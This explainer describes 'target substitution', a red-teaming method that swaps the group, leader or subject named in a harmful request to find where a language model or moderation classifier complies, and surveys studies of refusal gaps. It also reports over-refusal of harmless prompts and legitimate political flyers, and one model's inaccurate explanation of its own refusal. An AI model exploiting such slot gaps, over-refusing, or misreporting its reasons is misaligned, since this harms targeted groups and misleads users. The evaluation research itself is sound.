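# Target substitution: searching for weak points in AI safety training by changing who or what a harmful request is aimed at

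## What is target substitution?

Target substitution is a way of searching for weak points in the safety training of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone takes a request that the model ought to refuse, changes only the group, person, country or subject area it concerns, and tries one substitute after another until the model complies. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) give a simple case in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. A model declined to produce stereotypes about Mexican people, then listed some about French people when only the nationality changed. Some people run such searches because they want the harmful text. Others are red-teamers, who attack a system on behalf of its owner or the public to find its failures early.

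### Refusals, classifiers and jailbreaks

A model first learns to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, which gives it little reason to refuse requests. Developers add refusals later. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, describe the usual method as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) on harmful requests paired with refusals. The model has to learn from those pairs what makes a request harmful, and it can learn the wrong thing. Xue and colleagues argue that models also learn harmless cues that happen to occur in the training requests, and later refuse innocent questions that contain them. A group's name could be one such cue.

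*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's training procedure, which has two stages. The model first imitates example answers. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's own answers and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. The grader used to reward a correct decision to refuse or comply. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a plainly unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is, while a cautious, general answer can still score well. As a result, newer models often neither refuse nor comply outright, which makes compliance harder to count.

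A moderation classifier is a different safeguard. In its June 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic described its classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from responding. For certain subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Running a second AI system over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) put a classifier that needs less compute before a more accurate one. In one version, the first classifier screened all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the second. These classifiers read the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

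Large services combine these protections. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. A user whose request fails usually can't tell which layer stopped it, and the layers can differ between two products built on the same model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two have the same weights (the numbers that training produces) but different safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. So a compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that get carried out, describes a whole system in a particular configuration.

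A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around these protections. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it in terms of an attacker who takes a harmful prompt P that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P). The attack succeeds if the reply fulfills the intent of P. Typical transformations are role-play, hypothetical scenarios and fake instructions. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, meaning that the model's answer changes with how a request is presented even though the intent stays the same.

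Target substitution does nearly the opposite. It keeps the wording of the request the same, apart from one name, and changes part of the intent. The request needs no disguise. By the test that Xu and colleagues use, it isn't a jailbreak of the original request, since a verse insulting Town B does not satisfy someone who asked for a verse insulting Town A.

### Templates, slots and p(t, e)

A request template is a request with a blank in it, such as "Write an insulting verse about the residents of ____." The target is whatever the request is aimed at, here the people of some town. A slot is one target placed in the blank. Two prompts that differ only in their target form a counterfactual pair. Khorramrouz and Levy used 800 templates and 41 demographic groups, which gives 32,800 distinct prompts. They took the templates from an existing collection of prompts and favored short ones, because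 longer prompts tended to include details that fit only one group.

Write p(t, e) for the probability that the system complies with template t aimed at target e. It is a probability because chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, and the same prompt can draw a refusal at noon and a verse a minute later. For n targets, three quantities matter:

- the mean over targets, m(t) = (p(t, e₁) + … + p(t, eₙ)) / n
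- the per-target variance, V(t) = ((p(t, e₁) − m(t))² + … + (p(t, eₙ) − m(t))²) / n
- the worst slot, meaning the target for which p(t, e) is highest

Suppose two models face the insulting-verse template with three invented towns.

| | Town A | Town B | Town C | Mean | Variance | Worst slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2% | 4% | 30% | 12% | 0.016 | 30% |
| Model 2 | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 0 | 12% |

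If a safety report gave only the mean, the models would look equally safe. But a user who names Town C as the target gets a verse from Model 1 almost a third of the time.

The problem gets worse with longer lists. With 100 towns, a mean of 1% can mean that the model never insults 99 of them and always insults the other one. The variance wouldn't reveal this failure either, because it is only 0.0099, which is lower than Model 1's. A tester who cares about the worst slot therefore has to report its result directly.

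Low variance across groups is not a good sign by itself. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) measured defense rates, the share of attack prompts that fail to produce the harmful content, for attacks on various minority groups. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3, an open model family, had an average defense rate of 2% and a standard deviation across groups (the square root of the variance) of only 0.004, because it produced the harmful content for nearly every prompt, whichever group was targeted. The 32-billion-parameter version had a higher average defense rate, 16%, but also a higher standard deviation, 0.062.

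Real studies only approximate p(t, e). Khorramrouz and Levy sent each prompt once, so they saw only one answer for each combination of template and group. The rates they report for each group are averages over hundreds of templates, which can hide a weak template.

Studies also differ in what they count as complying. Khorramrouz and Levy use a separate category, partial refusal, for replies that do what the prompt asked but add a disclaimer or moral commentary. Brito and colleagues count those replies as successful attacks. That seems the better choice for judging harm, since adding an apology to an insulting verse doesn't make it less insulting. It also avoids relying on a distinction that is hard to measure automatically. When Khorramrouz and Levy checked their automatic sorting against human labels, it scored about 98% on refusals but only about 54% on compliance and 56% on partial refusal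 (on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms). Their refusal rates are therefore more trustworthy than their split between compliance and partial refusal.

### What has to stay fixed

A tester can learn how the target affects a model's answer only if everything else stays the same during the swap. Several other things can also change the answer, and their effects are easy to confuse with the target's.

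One is the identity of the requester, the person asking. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, separated the two with joke requests that have two blanks, one for the person telling the joke and one for the people it mocks. They compared the refusal rate when group A jokes about group B with the rate when the request names only group B. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming a straight speaker raised refusals of jokes about bisexual people by 20 percentage points. The target was the same throughout. (Strictly, the speaker in these templates is a character in the request, and the person typing could be anyone.)

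Services also adjust their responses based on who actually holds the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two testers with different account histories could therefore get different answers to the same request, so comparisons across targets should use one account or accounts with the same standing.

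The persona assigned to the model is another variable. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) estimated separate effects on refusal for the persona, the social group in question and the template. The social group was a dominant factor in all four models tested.

Changing the language of a request is harder than changing the town it names, because an insult may lose its meaning in translation. Brito and colleagues therefore used hateful text written for each language when they tested English and Portuguese. Someone who changes the language and the target together learns little about the effect of either.

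Small changes in wording can determine whether a model answers or refuses. Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts given to OpenAI's o3 that ask for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material. The model answered the one phrased like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more like a plan. A tester who rewrites the template to suit each target may therefore measure the effect of the new wording rather than the effect of the target.

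The fictional or argumentative framing matters at least as much. Brito and colleagues used four jailbreak strategies, and the average defense rate in English ranged from about 39% when the prompt hid its meaning in unusual formats or languages to about 7% when it presented the hateful claim as an exercise in logic. Because the choice of strategy has such a large effect, a study has to use the same strategies for every group, as theirs does.

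Their comparison still changes more than the target, because each attack prompt is built from an existing piece of hate speech about that particular group, with about 2,000 pieces per group in each language. Differences between the source texts could therefore also explain differences between groups, so Brito and colleagues go too far when they say that controlling the strategy leaves the model's safety training as the sole explanation. If the texts about one group happen to be more explicit, a model could refuse prompts about that group more often for that reason alone, and drawing more samples from the same texts wouldn't fix this. Khorramrouz and Levy's templates don't have this weakness.

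### Groups, names and subjects

The blank in a template can be a social group (such as a nationality, a religion, a profession or the residents of a town), a named person or institution, or a subject domain such as chemistry or computer security.

Swapping one social group for another comes closest to keeping the rest of the request fixed. An insulting verse about the people of Town A and one about the people of Town B are the same task, in the same form, and normally fall under the same rule. If a model reliably writes one and refuses the other, the name is the only remaining explanation. The match isn't perfect, because abuse of a persecuted minority may do more damage than abuse of a comfortable majority, and people disagree about whether a model should take that into account.

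Changing the person named in a request also changes other facts that affect the response. A rude poem about a head of government is ordinary satire in many places, but the same poem about a private individual may be harassment. How easily a false accusation qualifies as defamation also depends on whom it names. Models also have a lot of information about famous people and almost none about most others, so even a fully compliant model will write something more pointed about one person than about another.

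Changing the subject domain may change the harm itself. If the blank in "Explain how to get past the security of ____" changes from a bicycle lock to a hospital's computer network, the worst plausible outcome changes from a stolen bicycle to a danger to patients. Developers write different rules for different domains. In the training that Yuan and colleagues describe, every prompt belongs to a safety category with its own specification of what is unsafe. Anthropic designed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competitor), and at launch they diverted most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the older model. A gap in p(t, e) between domains may therefore be what the developer intended. To call it a flaw, a tester would have to show that the two requests carry similar risks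 and fall under similar rules, which is much more work than swapping one town for another.

### Any target, or one in particular

How much a weak slot matters depends on what the searcher wants. Some people want harmful content about any target, such as a troll who wants abuse to post and doesn't much mind who suffers it, or a critic who wants a screenshot of a chatbot behaving badly. They succeed as soon as the model complies for one slot, so the weakest slot matters most, and more attempts improve their chances.

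Someone with a grudge against Town A wants content only about Town A, so only p(t, Town A) matters for that person. In the table, Model 1 protects Town A better than Model 2 does (2% versus 12%), but it is also easier for the troll to exploit (30% versus 12%), so neither model is safer against both people.

The two aims partly overlap, because text about one target can sometimes be adapted to another. Khorramrouz and Levy tested this on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024. They took harmful text that the model had written about one group and asked it to adapt the text to a group for which it had refused the original request. It did so in most of the cases that their annotators checked. If Model 1 behaves the same way, the person with the grudge can get a verse about Town C and have it rewritten to be about Town A, so the 2% in the table is a poor measure of how safe Town A is. This works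 for towns because the verse needs little more than a new name, but changing the noun in instructions for opening a bicycle lock doesn't produce instructions for breaking into a hospital network.

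## How much does refusal change when only the targeted group changes?

How much refusal changes depends heavily on how the request is made. The tested models rarely carry out a plainly worded hateful request in full, and the differences between groups are mostly moderate or small. The differences can be very large when a jailbreak disguises the request. Brito and colleagues found that a single model's defense rates for different groups were up to 42 percentage points apart.

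### Plainly worded requests

Khorramrouz and Levy sent their 32,800 prompts to three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They tested Gemini twice, once with its adjustable safety filters off and once with them set to block only content with a high probability of being unsafe. The templates are requests for various kinds of hateful writing, such as an essay arguing that members of some group shouldn't hold important jobs. Two people labeled a random sample of 500 replies, of which about 86% were refusals, 10% were partial refusals and 4% were full compliance.

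The models mostly gave more protection to groups that people think of as vulnerable. Among religious groups, all of them refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists, with atheists and Christians also near the bottom. Mexicans were among the three most protected nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and French people were among the least protected. The rankings of other nationalities varied more. Chinese people and Iranians ranked high in GPT-4o, while Ethiopians and Congolese people ranked high in Llama. Heterosexual people were the least protected sexual orientation group in every model, but the most protected group varied by model. In Gemini and Llama, transgender men and women had more protection than other men and women.

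GPT-4o showed no such difference on gender. For each attribute and each model, Khorramrouz and Levy ran a chi-square test, which checks whether the mix of replies differs among groups by more than chance would explain. Fifteen of the sixteen tests found a difference, and GPT-4o on gender was the exception. (They report its p-value as 0.087 in one place and 0.209 in another, both above the usual cutoff of 0.05.)

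The rates for individual groups appear only in charts, but the reported test statistics allow a rough estimate of how large the differences are. Cramér's V measures this from 0, when the group makes no difference to the reply, to 1, when the group fully determines it. It is about 0.33 for gender in Llama 3.1, 0.17 for nationality in GPT-4o and 0.04 for gender in GPT-4o. So the target does affect the reply, but someone who knew only the target couldn't predict the reply with much confidence.

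For a person looking for a weak slot, it is more useful to know how many templates a model refuses for every group. Khorramrouz and Levy counted the prompts of this kind in order to compare the length of refusals (which were longest, on average, when the target was men). Dividing their counts by the number of groups gives the number of templates, out of 800:

| | 5 gender groups | 5 sexual orientations | 11 religious terms | 21 nationalities |
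|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 644 | 407 | 510 | 430 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 301 | 455 | 328 | 292 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters off | 494 | 643 | 543 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filters on | 515 | 597 | 449 | 303 |

(The study lists ten religions. The eleventh term is apparently "Jewish people", which it tried as an alternative to "Jews".)

GPT-4o refused 430 templates for all 21 nationalities. The other 370, nearly half, each drew at least one reply that wasn't a full refusal, even though the model refused most individual prompts. Some of this is due to chance. A model that refused each prompt with 97% probability, whatever the nationality, would refuse all 21 versions of a template only about half the time. Khorramrouz and Levy sent each prompt once, so we can't tell from their data whether a particular failure to refuse was due to the nationality or to chance.

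Repeating each prompt would help measure how much refusal depends on the targeted group. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) sent each of its requests to alter photographs of people five times under identical conditions. A GPT model refused edits involving the word "gay" more often than edits involving "straight", and refused more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones.

Kim and colleagues found much larger differences with joke requests, but they swapped the speaker and the target at the same time, so the differences can't be attributed to the target alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by wealthy people about poor people 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse, a difference of 54 of the 80 templates. They also tested Grok 4, a 2025 model, because its developer had trained it with less censorship. The same swap changed its refusal rate by only 3.8 points,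 although swapping Black and White people still changed it by 25. Each of these figures comes from the pair with the largest difference in its category.

Combining identities isn't an easy way around the protection. Khorramrouz and Levy tried 24 combinations, such as Mexican men, on half of their templates. When they combined a weakly protected identity with a strongly protected one, refusal rates did not differ significantly from those for the strongly protected group alone. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised refusals considerably, and GPT-4o refused requests targeting some of these combinations more often than requests targeting transgender people in general. But combining two strongly protected identities usually produced a refusal rate between their separate rates.

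### Toxic statements

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found smaller differences with another kind of undisguised prompt. They tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on ToxiGen, a collection of about 250,000 machine-written texts about 13 groups, around half of them toxic. Many of the texts are statements rather than instructions, so a model can reply safely by disagreeing, without refusing. A reply counted as harmful compliance if it agreed with the toxic text or produced more text like it.

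For Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance ranged from 0.04% for prompts targeting Muslims to 0.20% for prompts targeting women. With roughly 10,000 toxic prompts per group, those rates amount to about 4 and 20 harmful replies. The measured rate varied more with the choice of AI judge than with the targeted group. One judge put the model's overall rate at 0.11% and another at 1.12%, mainly because they classified replies that mixed some assistance with disclaimers differently.

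A few models did much worse. Airavata, a small model built for Hindi speakers, had a harmful compliance rate of 8.99% for people with mental disabilities and 2.58% for Asian people. Al Hasan and Biswas's results by group don't support their conclusion that models in general protect disabled people poorly. Of the 22 models in their tables (their text says 21), only Airavata clearly had its highest rate for people with mental disabilities. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for them.

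### Jailbreak prompts

Brito and colleagues found weak protection for disabled people, using prompts that disguise the request. They had a large Qwen model rewrite hateful texts as jailbreaks. Each of the 43,961 prompts combines a text about one group, one of 21 kinds of scenario (such as history, mythology or travel) and one of four jailbreak strategies. The prompts cover 16 groups, 13 in English and 9 in Portuguese, with some in both.

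The 14 models were Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 in four sizes each, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Three AI judges voted on whether each of the 615,454 replies was harmful, and the majority vote matched human labels about 90% of the time.

In English, the largest models defended Black people at least 15 points better than their own averages, and people with physical disabilities 7 to 20 points worse. Protection for Mexican people was strong and protection for Chinese people was weak, though both are frequent targets of xenophobia. The scenario made almost no difference. For the groups that appear in both languages, the deviations from the average defense rate, in percentage points, were:

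| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The groups rank similarly in both languages, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but the gap between the top and bottom groups is about 20 points in English and about 9 in Portuguese. Testing only in English would therefore have identified the right groups at the top and bottom but greatly overstated the gap in Portuguese.

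### Did only the target change?

The main reason to doubt these gaps is that Brito and colleagues used different hateful texts for each group. For example, they present two prompts for Llama 3.3 70B as evidence that the model protects Mexican people but not Chinese people. Both prompts use the same strategy and the same kind of scenario, but they ask for different things. The model refused the prompt about Mexican people, which asks for a policy restricting where a population may settle. It answered the prompt about Chinese people, which asks for a handicap rule in an imaginary relay race. A model with no bias might also refuse the first and answer the second.

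To check whether the gaps were due to chance, Brito and colleagues resampled their prompts 1,000 times and found a typical margin of error of about 2 points for each group in each model. The large gaps therefore aren't sampling noise, though they could still come from the texts. The smaller gaps are less certain than the paper suggests. Brito and colleagues report that no deviation changed direction under resampling, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero for nearly a third of the combinations of model and group.

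The Portuguese results count somewhat against the idea that the texts explain all the differences between groups. Those prompts came from a different collection of hateful texts, yet Black people still ranked highest and disabled people lowest. A quirk of one collection wouldn't produce that pattern in both, but a general difference in how people insult each group could. For example, contempt for disabled people may be harder for models to recognize if it often sounds like pity or concern in both languages.

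A related problem is that a group can have a high refusal rate simply because more of the texts about it are toxic. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating each group's refusal rate separately for toxic and harmless texts, then combining the two in the same proportions for every group. For Llama 3 8B, this changed no group's rate by more than 1.16 points. The correction doesn't account for how toxic each toxic text is.

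Khorramrouz and Levy's fixed templates avoid both problems, so their study is the best evidence that the target itself makes a difference, even though the gaps it found are smaller. Brito and colleagues have better evidence of how badly a group can fare when attackers use realistic material about it, which may matter most to its members.

### Why jailbreaks produce larger gaps

Part of the difference between plain prompts and jailbreaks is arithmetic. Suppose a model refuses with probability p, and that its log-odds of refusing, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a sum of three things:

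ln(p / (1 − p)) = h + c − d

Here h is how harmful the request looks, c is extra caution about the particular target, and d is how much the disguise helps. Suppose also that the model is more cautious about Town A than about Town B, by 2 units of c. For three values of d, the refusal rates could be:

| | Town A | Town B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (d = 0) | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 points |
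| Fairly good jailbreak (d = 5) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Very good jailbreak (d = 9) | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4 points |

The model's extra caution about Town A is the same in every row, but it produces only a small gap in refusal rates when the model refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing, and a clear gap in between. Real safeguards may not follow this formula, and a jailbreak might also change c, for instance by hiding every sign of harm except the group's name. Still, the example shows that a small gap on plain requests doesn't guarantee a small gap on jailbreaks.

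The studies also count different things as failures. On ToxiGen, politely disagreeing with a toxic statement counts as safe behavior. To prevent that response, Brito and colleagues had the rewriting model state the hateful claim as an established premise, because when prompts posed it as an open question, models could answer by correcting it.

### Do larger models protect groups less equally?

Brito and colleagues argue that defense rates vary more between targeted groups in larger models. Between the smaller and larger Qwen-3 models described earlier, the average defense rate rose from 2% to 16% and the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.062. In the Gemma 3 family, the standard deviation rose from 0.025 at 1 billion parameters to nearly 0.095 at 27 billion. They conclude that larger models use their extra capacity to protect prominent groups.

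Much of the increase in spread from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one is a floor effect, because a model that defends almost nobody has little room for differences between groups. For moderate differences, the standard deviation of the defense rates is roughly the standard deviation of the log-odds times m(1 − m), where m is the average rate. That multiplier is 0.134 for the larger model and 0.020 for the smaller one. If the log-odds had varied as much between groups in the smaller model as in the larger one, the smaller model's defense rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.009. It was 0.004, so the floor explains about a sevenfold increase and leaves a further factor of about two unexplained.

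Even that factor is uncertain. If the smaller model had the same 2% defense rate for every group, chance alone would still produce a standard deviation of about 0.003 between groups with 2,000 prompts each. Most of the variance in the smaller model could therefore be noise, which makes that model a poor baseline for measuring how inequality grows.

The larger Qwen model also protected every group better than the smaller one did, including the least protected, though the gains were very unequal. It defended against 31% of attacks on Black people, 8% of those on people with physical disabilities and 7% of those on people with mental disabilities. Brito and colleagues say that protection for disabled people stagnated, but the smaller model defended against only 2% of attacks on average, and its rates varied so little between groups that it can't have defended any group against more than about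 4%. Both models would still be easy to exploit for someone who wants hateful text about any group at all.

Llama-3.2-1B, one of the smallest models in the study, is the clearest evidence that size doesn't determine the outcome. Its average defense rate was 36%, much higher than the largest Qwen model's. Its standard deviation of 0.059 was about the same as that model's, and its spread in log-odds was only a little more than half as large. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that size doesn't determine the outcome and attribute the differences to training. Their data can't fully separate the two because the four sizes of Llama came from three releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), whose training may have differed. Still, the larger models in these families had larger gaps in percentage points.

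They also ran a training experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, which improved its defenses even for a group left out of the training data.

### Harmless requests

A model can refuse more often for one group because it recognizes hatred of that group better, or because it reacts to the group's name. Distinguishing these possibilities requires harmless prompts, which the tests by Khorramrouz and Levy and by Brito and colleagues didn't include.

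Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless ToxiGen texts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen texts overall. These differences are far larger than the model's differences in harmful compliance, and more trustworthy because the two AI judges agreed almost perfectly about refusals. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who had written only about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a response might seem discriminatory.

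Models that refused more harmless prompts weren't safer, either. Across the models in the study, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was practically zero (about −0.03). Airavata refused about 41% of the harmless prompts in another test set, OR-Bench, and still complied with about 12% of the harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused under 1% of the harmless prompts and complied with under 1% of the harmful ones.

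A more recent model has the same problem in English. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. Prompts about race or ethnicity accounted for 61.5% of the refusals, and the model refused 17.8% of the prompts that used the phrase "Black person". A Gemini model refused none in either language. Since the prompts were harmless, the refusals suggest that GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words, though the test didn't examine the model's internals.

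### Moderation classifiers

A classifier in front of a model may treat groups differently even if the model itself does not. An early test appears in Rozado's (2023) *Danger in the Machine*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 sentences about each group, then ran them through the January 2023 version of OpenAI's moderation system. The system gave higher hate scores to insults about women than to the same insults about men, and higher scores to insults about liberals than about conservatives. Whether a sentence named women or men explained about 8% of the variation in scores.

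Disabled people were at the top of his list, and wealthy people and Republicans were at the bottom. But in the jailbreak results, disabled people had some of the weakest protection. One safeguard's ranking of groups may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) is a much larger test, covering seven systems and 125 groups. Its 1.3 million sentences include the same 7,668 hateful sentences for each group, with only the group's name changed, plus positive and neutral sentences for comparison. Hateful sentences scored an average of 0.82 across the seven systems (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the target was a sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.77 for gender, but only 0.58 for social class and 0.56 for level of education.

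Much of their paper concerns disagreement between systems. For target substitution, what matters is the difference within one system, and their averages for two groups show how much that varies:

| System | "Christians" | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
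| Google's Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |

A service flags a sentence when its score crosses a threshold. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that this threshold was about 0.40 for OpenAI's system and about 0.63 for Mistral's. The average score for "woke people" in OpenAI's system is very close to the threshold, so changes in wording that would make no difference for a group with high scores could determine whether a sentence about "woke people" is flagged.

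Mistral's system gave nearly every hateful sentence a score close to 1. This ceiling effect left little room for differences between groups, so the system looks the fairest in the table. It also gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's system gave them about 0.02. People can reasonably prefer either behavior, but Mistral's scores evidently depended heavily on the group's name.

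A moderation system can block harmless material about a group while missing hatred toward the same group. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often flagged harmless material about LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hatred, but missed a lot of coded hatred toward them that contained no obvious keywords. A system that relies on names and slurs would make both mistakes. Swapping group names in a fixed, explicit template would reveal the excessive flagging but could easily miss the failure to detect coded hatred.

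### Current frontier models

None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, both from 2026. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 responds harmlessly to a high share of harmful requests and has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic also found Opus 5 comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of evaluations that includes bias.

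These summaries combine all targets, so they don't show which target has the worst results. The models may well have smaller gaps between groups than their predecessors, if only because they refuse more reliably overall. But in these studies of harmful requests, the newest models with results by group are from 2025, and the largest gaps come from jailbreaks against models that developers have since replaced.

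## Do safeguards also differ between named people, countries and subject areas?

They do, and the difference between named people can be complete. A model may always write a protest flyer against one head of state and always refuse to write one against another. Some voice-cloning services have blocked all imitation of certain politicians while allowing imitation of others. Differences between subject areas, such as weapons and hate speech, also look large but are much harder to interpret.

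### Criticizing governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used fixed templates to test how models respond to requests about leaders and governments. The Board, a panel of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, put seven kinds of request to ten commercial models in March 2026. Two asked for criticism of the target, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion about the target, such as whether the user should support it. Of the last two, one asked for an argument that violence against the target is justified, and the other asked for a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

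The prompts covered 40 targets, four in each of ten places: a named leader, a high office, an institution such as a ruling party, and the government as a whole. Five of the places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent every prompt five times and collected 13,524 responses.

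The models refused 14% of the flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. They refused 41% of the requests for opinions in both groups. They refused more than 90% of the requests involving violence, with almost no gap between the groups. Percentage points can hide a gap when refusal rates are that high, but the Board also ran a regression on the log-odds of refusal. A restrictive place added about 2.2 to the log-odds for criticism (with a wide margin of error, from 1.0 to 3.3) and about 0.2 for violence, which could be chance.

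The target mattered most for requests that a model has little reason to refuse. Most of these were requests for legitimate political speech, and the Board didn't try to jailbreak the models. A model should write a flyer against a president when asked, so any failure here is a refusal. The study shows that refusal depends on the target, but it doesn't show a successful attack.

Grok 4 Fast is a partial exception. It refused 89% of the violent requests about restrictive places but only 61% of those about permissive ones, so aiming such a request at a democracy would have made it more likely to succeed. However, the Board counted even a limerick with oblique or cartoonish violence as compliance, and such a limerick falls far short of incitement.

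The models also differed greatly. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or limerick about anyone, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally for permissive and restrictive places (23% and 24%). The refusal rate rose from 0% for permissive places to 30% for restrictive ones with Llama 4 Maverick, from 1% to 30% with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 16% to 59% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, had smaller gaps than these three American models, at 26 and 28 percentage points.

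For flyers about named leaders, the Oversight Board gives counts for three models. The table shows how many of the five requests each model refused:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
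| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Five tries are too few to establish small differences. A model that refuses 45% of the time would still write all five flyers about once in twenty. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between zero refusals and five.

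Local law predicts these individual results less well than it predicts the averages. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, although Turkey punishes criticism of its leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write four of the five about Lai, although Taiwan strongly protects speech. Across all the flyers and limericks, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of those about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive places.

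Someone who asked about only one leader could not have noticed any of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan, citing a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers about Trump. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal isn't reliable evidence of the cause.

The flyer template is a flawed test of the target because it also sets the protest in the country being criticized. Changing "the UK" to "Thailand" therefore changes both who is being criticized and how much danger the protesters are in. Some of the refusals mentioned risks to people. The Board suggests that people in Brisbane might get less help with a protest against China or Saudi Arabia, but it never tested a flyer for a protest there. The limerick request avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a protest, but the 14% and 34% figures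 combine the results of both requests.

The Board also tested only in English, through developer interfaces, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off. The same models could behave differently in consumer apps or in other languages. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy.

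### When the model answers, but worse

Models can refuse at the same rate for two targets and still give very different answers. When the models in the Oversight Board's study gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers against protesting restrictive governments, 57% came with reasoning that explicitly mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 answers against protesting permissive ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 was favorable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its opinions about them. DeepSeek-R1 was favorable in 84% of its opinions about China and 2% of those about Turkey.

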